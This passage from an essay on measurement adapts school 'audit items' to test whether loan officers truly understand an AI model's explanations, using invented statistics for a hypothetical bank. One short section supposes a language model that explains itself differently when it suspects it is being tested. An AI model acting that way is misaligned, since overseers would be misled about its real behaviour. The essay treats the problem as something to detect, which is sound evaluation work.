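Some of their audit items tested state standards that had never appeared in the test. Others covered a standard more broadly than the test usually did. For example, if a standard mentions both rotating and enlarging shapes but the test has only covered rotation, an audit item could cover enlargement. The researchers also used some content that was in national or Massachusetts standards but not in New York's, which they accept is more controversial.

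| Trial | Where pupils met the audit items | Audit items per pupil | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A separate tryout of new questions | 6 | Small samples, and pupils may not have tried hard |
| B | The state test | 4 | Very few audit items |
| C | The state test, after the state added previously untested standards | More than in A or B | The state's contractor chose the items |

Inflation had begun years before the trials, so the researchers couldn't treat the raw gap between ordinary and audit items as a measure of it. For each group of pupils,

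gap = inflation + difference in difficulty

If the difference in difficulty is the same for two groups, subtracting one group's gap from the other's leaves only the difference in inflation. The researchers therefore looked at pupils who had scored up to three points below "Proficient" the year before. Schools had the most to gain from preparing these pupils, because a few more points would move them into "Proficient", the category that counted.

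In fourth grade, the gap was wider for these pupils than for others in all seven usable versions of the test, with p < .001 in six of them. In Trial C, it was also wider for fourth-graders from low-income families, but that effect was only about a third as large. Both usable seventh-grade versions showed a wider gap for pupils just below the line. In eighth grade, one of the two usable versions from Trial B showed the expected effect and the other showed almost none, while Trial A had no clear pattern.

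Koretz and colleagues had to discard nearly half of all versions because the gap scores were almost entirely noise. A difference between two scores is often much less reliable than either score. If both scores vary by about the same amount, then

reliability of the gap = (average reliability − correlation)/(1 − correlation)

Suppose the ordinary items have a reliability of .90, a few audit items have a reliability of .40, and the two scores correlate at .55. The reliability of the gap between the scores is (.65 − .55)/.45, or .22, so more than three quarters of its variation is noise. The researchers kept any version that reached .05. They think the main cause was too few audit items, not too few pupils.

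Some audit items also weren't novel enough. The researchers kept many of them close to the ordinary questions to avoid introducing other differences, and most of the seventh-grade sets were barely harder than the ordinary items. In eighth grade, Trial C failed for a reason that may be more encouraging. The state seemed to have made its ordinary questions less predictable, which left little for the audit items to detect.

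The trials are good evidence that audit items can detect inflation, at least in fourth grade. But researchers ran them only where they already knew scores were inflated, so the trials don't show how often audit items would indicate inflation where there is none. The difference in difficulty between the two kinds of item may also have varied between groups. Pupils just below the line have middling scores, while the others include very strong pupils, who may do equally well on both kinds, and very weak pupils, who may do equally badly on both. In a 2020 interview quoted by Nonpartisan Education, a website critical of this research, Koretz said that researchers had learned very little about which predictable patterns allow the most inflation.

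### Experiments, adaptive tests and audit items

In *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*, one of several published comments on Koretz and Béguin's proposal, Briggs (2010) argues that researchers should rely on well-designed experiments instead of audit items. Random assignment would deal with the problem that pupils just below the line differ from others in more than how much preparation they get. But an experiment still needs a good test. The imagined study of the loan model had a properly chosen comparison group and correctly measured a gain of twenty points, but its test hardly mentioned postcodes. Studies of explanations can easily use both random assignment and audit items.

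*Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick, 2010) discusses computerised adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each person's next question based on their earlier answers. With a large and varied pool of questions, such a test would be hard to prepare for. Koretz and Béguin considered making a whole test unpredictable but thought this would be impractical because it would require too many new questions and make results hard to compare between years. This is less of a problem for the loan model, since a computer can generate thousands of applications and the model's own outputs are the right answers.

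Another commentator objects that Koretz and Béguin treat the target as though it were the construct. The target of the loan test is a range of things officers should be able to do, while the construct is the understanding that is supposed to enable them to do those things. Audit items show whether a gain extends across the target. They can't prove that understanding produced the gain, since someone with a complete lookup table would also predict the audit cases correctly. But they rule out many of the easier ways to get a high score without understanding.

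### An audit for explanation tests

A test of explanations could apply the same idea in six steps. The audit would mainly check whether an officer's ability to predict the loan model's output in ordinary cases shows that she understands the model, which is one step in the argument from her score to her fitness to oversee it.

| Step | What the bank would do | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
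| Sample from a written target | List the rules and abilities that matter, then draw items for each | Construct underrepresentation |
| Hide part of the sample | Keep some items from whoever writes or trains the explainer | Reallocation and coaching |
| Add errors and hidden factors | Include bad loans the model approves and high earners it refuses for their postcode | Solving the task instead of predicting the AI, and relying on an incomplete rule |
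| Change the format | Ask for a reason, or for the smallest change that would reverse a decision | Skill at one kind of question |
| Remove the explanation | Test officers without the chart on screen | Label leakage |
| Retest later | Give new items a few weeks afterwards | Memory that lasts only for the session |

No study described here combines all six steps, but several use some of them. Hong and Roth sampled seven kinds of changed question and reported each separately, but they had no written target that set how much each kind should count.

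Hidden items are most common in work on training. Hase and Potts tested their models on planted cues that had not appeared in training, but the gains did not carry over to questions changed in other ways. A hidden set can reveal more when it differs more from the visible one. If the bank hid half of a batch of income cases, an explainer that knew only the income rule would do well on both halves. The 400 borderline requests used by Pres and colleagues were a better check because they did not depend on the explanations.

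Testers can include the AI's errors by selecting cases, as Hase and Bansal did, so that the AI is wrong on half of them. Hidden factors are harder to include because the tester has to know what they are, so Sieker and colleagues created one by removing the colour from pictures before the AI saw them, and Hase and Potts planted a cue. Testers should also include cases without the hidden factor. If every unusual application in the bank's test led to a refusal, officers could learn to refuse anything unusual.

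A change of format can be as simple as an extra question at the end, as when Baer and colleagues asked people to describe the AI's pattern. It can also be a second task, as in *Rules or Weights?*, where Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked people to change an input to reverse the output. The new format should not require unrelated skills. A long written answer, for example, would partly test how well officers write.

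The wine study tested everyone both with and without explanations, which is better than doing only one. If officers do well only when the chart is on screen, they may be reading the answer from it, or they may be using it as the bank intends, if the chart will always be there at work. The test without the chart measures what they have learned about the model in general, and the test with it measures whether they can use the chart. A baseline that contains only the leaked label would help distinguish proper use of the chart from reading off the answer.

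Delayed tests are the least common design. Most of the experiments with people described here took place in one session. Wijekoon and colleagues brought 35 people back after four weeks, but only to repeat their ratings. Results from schools suggest that a delay could make a large difference. *Cramming* (2021) studied pupils who failed an exam and could retake it shortly afterwards, which gave teachers a strong reason to teach to the test. Their scores rose by 0.14 standard deviations on the retake, but only about 30 per cent of that gain, or roughly 0.04, remained a year later.

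A gain can fade because people forget things they once understood, so fading alone doesn't prove that the first score was inflated. The bank should also retest the officers who saw no explanation, and use new applications so that nobody can rely on remembered answers. If the advantage of the officers who saw the explanation falls from twenty points to five, the explanation may still have taught them something real that they need to review. The five-point advantage is the more useful figure for an officer who will oversee the model for a year.

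### A worked example

Suppose the bank randomly assigns 200 officers to two groups of 100. One group studies past applications with explanations, and the other studies the same applications without them. Everyone then takes a test that mixes ordinary items with audit items in random order. The audit items include postcode cases, debts close to the limit and applications in the form of a letter. These results are invented:

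| | No explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | .60 | .82 | .22 |
| Audit items | .52 | .58 | .06 |

The gain is .22 on ordinary items and .06 on audit items, so most of the improvement (.22 − .06 = .16) does not carry over to the audit items.

To see how precise this figure is, suppose that people's scores have a standard deviation of .15 on each set of items and that the two scores are uncorrelated. The difference between one person's two scores then has a variance of .15² + .15² = .045. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the gains is

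√(.045/100 + .045/100) = .03

The 95 per cent margin of error is about twice the standard error, so the data are compatible with a difference between .10 and .22. The estimate is more precise if people who do well on ordinary items also tend to do well on audit items. With a correlation of .5, the standard error falls to about .02. The gain of .06 on the audit items is small but probably real, since its standard error is also about .02.

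These standard errors reflect only the choice of people, but the choice of audit items matters too, as the New York trials showed. Suppose the test has twelve audit items, and the true gain varies across possible audit items with a standard deviation of .20. The choice of items then adds a standard error of .20/√12, or .058, to the average gain. Combining this with the .03 gives a total standard error of about .065, so the difference could be from about .03 to .29. Writing more audit items would narrow that range, while testing a thousand more officers would barely change it.

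The .16 is not itself the amount of inflation. If ordinary items represent a share w of the target and audit items represent the rest, the gain on the target is

w × .22 + (1 − w) × .06

A test made up only of ordinary items would inflate the gain on the target by (1 − w) × .16. If w is .7, the gain on the target is .17 and the inflation is about .05. If w is .5, the gain is .14 and the inflation is .08. Interpreting the result therefore requires the bank's written target, just as choosing the items does.

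This calculation suits content audit items, because the officers' gain on ordinary cases is real and the audit items cover something else. Style audit items need a different interpretation. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) explains that reallocation makes the total score misleading, while coaching can make even a single topic's score misleading. If officers can apply the income rule to a form but not to a letter, it is doubtful that they learned the rule. The bank should therefore report content and style items separately.

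### Other reasons for a gap

A ceiling effect occurs when people are so close to full marks that their scores can't rise much. In the example, it would affect the ordinary items more than the audit items, so the true difference could be larger than .16. With different scores, comparing raw gains could mislead the bank. If the explanation raised ordinary scores from .90 to .96 and audit scores from .50 to .60, the audit items would show the larger gain, but the explanation would have corrected 60 per cent of the baseline's errors on ordinary items and only 20 per cent on audit items. In the original example, those shares are 55 per cent for ordinary items and about 13 per cent for audit items, so both measures lead to the same conclusion.

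Audit items may also be harder to teach. An officer can learn an income threshold in a minute, but may need many examples to see that debts matter only in relation to income. Even an excellent explanation might produce a smaller gain on the audit items. To check this, the bank could add a third group that is given a full account of the model's rules and time to practise. If that group scores .80 on the audit items, officers can learn the material and the original explanation failed to teach it. If it scores only .60, most of the gap arises because the items are harder to learn. Koretz and Béguin similarly use pupils elsewhere to find out how hard the audit items are without test preparation.

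Unfamiliar question formats may also confuse people. Officers who see a letter after twenty forms might guess because they don't know what to do with it. A practice item in each format would help, as long as it doesn't reveal a rule.

Finally, an explanation may have a narrower purpose than the test. A counterfactual explanation that tells one applicant what income she needs shouldn't be expected to help anyone predict decisions that depend on postcode. A gap in scores would then be a reason not to claim that the explanation improves understanding of the whole model, but it would not be a fault in the explanation.

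### When audit items stop working

Audit items lose their value once people know what they contain. Koretz quotes a 1951 warning by E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of school tests, that what a widely used test measures tends to become "the real objective of instruction". Koretz and Béguin suggest rotating several sets of audit items, or giving them to only a sample of pupils at first so that they stay unfamiliar to everyone else. They also think an independent body may be needed to run an audit, because everyone in a school system wants scores to rise and an audit can only leave the gains as they are or reduce them. For the same reason, whoever invents an explanation method should not hold the hidden items used to test it.

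Hidden items can produce inflated scores even if nobody reads them. Suppose a team tests twenty equally good versions of an explanation, each on its own two groups of 100, and publishes the version with the highest audit gain. With a standard error of about .02, luck alone would raise that gain by about .04, which is most of the .06 in the example. A training run that compares thousands of versions would make this much worse. Developers can avoid this inflation by choosing a version with one set of items and reporting its score on another set that they use only once.

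The bank would also need to repeat the audit after attaching consequences to the test. Scores for an explanation might be only slightly inflated among volunteers, but much more inflated once officers' jobs depend on passing and they start to share questions. Ho and Polikoff write that evidence from low-stakes testing is not enough to support using a test for accountability.

### Explainers that recognise a test

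A language model may explain itself differently when it suspects a test. During alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended, models sometimes write that they may be being tested. This doesn't show that their explanations change as a result. But if the model mentioned postcodes only when it suspected an audit, officers would do better in the audit than at work.

The bank could reduce this risk by auditing explanations the model had already given to real applicants and choosing the test items afterwards, so that the model could not adjust its explanations to those items. The model might still have responded in ordinary use as if it were being tested, and a model that always does this may explain itself well for as long as it continues. Comparing explanations from ordinary use with those from an obvious test would show whether the setting affects the explanations.

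People can recognise audit items too. An officer who sees two applications that differ only in postcode will guess that postcodes matter. To prevent this, the bank could separate the two applications and include other pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as the applicant's first name.

### Rare cases and unknown rules

In four of every hundred ordinary applications to the invented bank, the model refuses a higher earner because of their postcode. The bank would need to sample about 500 applications at random to find twenty such cases. For a rule that decides one application in a thousand, it would need about 20,000. It could instead find rare cases by editing real applications and running the model on them, which takes little work. It could then include many of these cases in the test and give each less weight when estimating how well officers would do on ordinary applications.

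However, editing works only if someone thinks to change the right detail. Random sampling can reveal rules that nobody expected, but it can also miss them. A rule that decides one application in a hundred has about a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 300. The bank would do best to use both methods and add any case that an officer or applicant has complained about.

Perhaps nobody knows all the rules a large language model follows, or whether its behaviour follows anything as simple as a rule. A test that asks people to predict the model's output can still work, because the output provides the right answer. Marking people's explanations of that output is much harder, since there may be no trusted explanation to compare them with. Testers can plant a known influence on the output, but people who learn to recognise it may not recognise influences that arise on their own.

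The written target for such a model will also be incomplete, so the audit will miss whatever its designers overlooked. Koretz and Béguin warn of the same problem in schools, where a small audit may miss inflation. A large gap between ordinary and audit items is therefore easier to interpret than a small one. If officers gain .22 on ordinary items and .20 on audit items, the bank has good evidence that they learned what the audit items cover, but the audit may still omit a rule that neither the officers nor the testers know.
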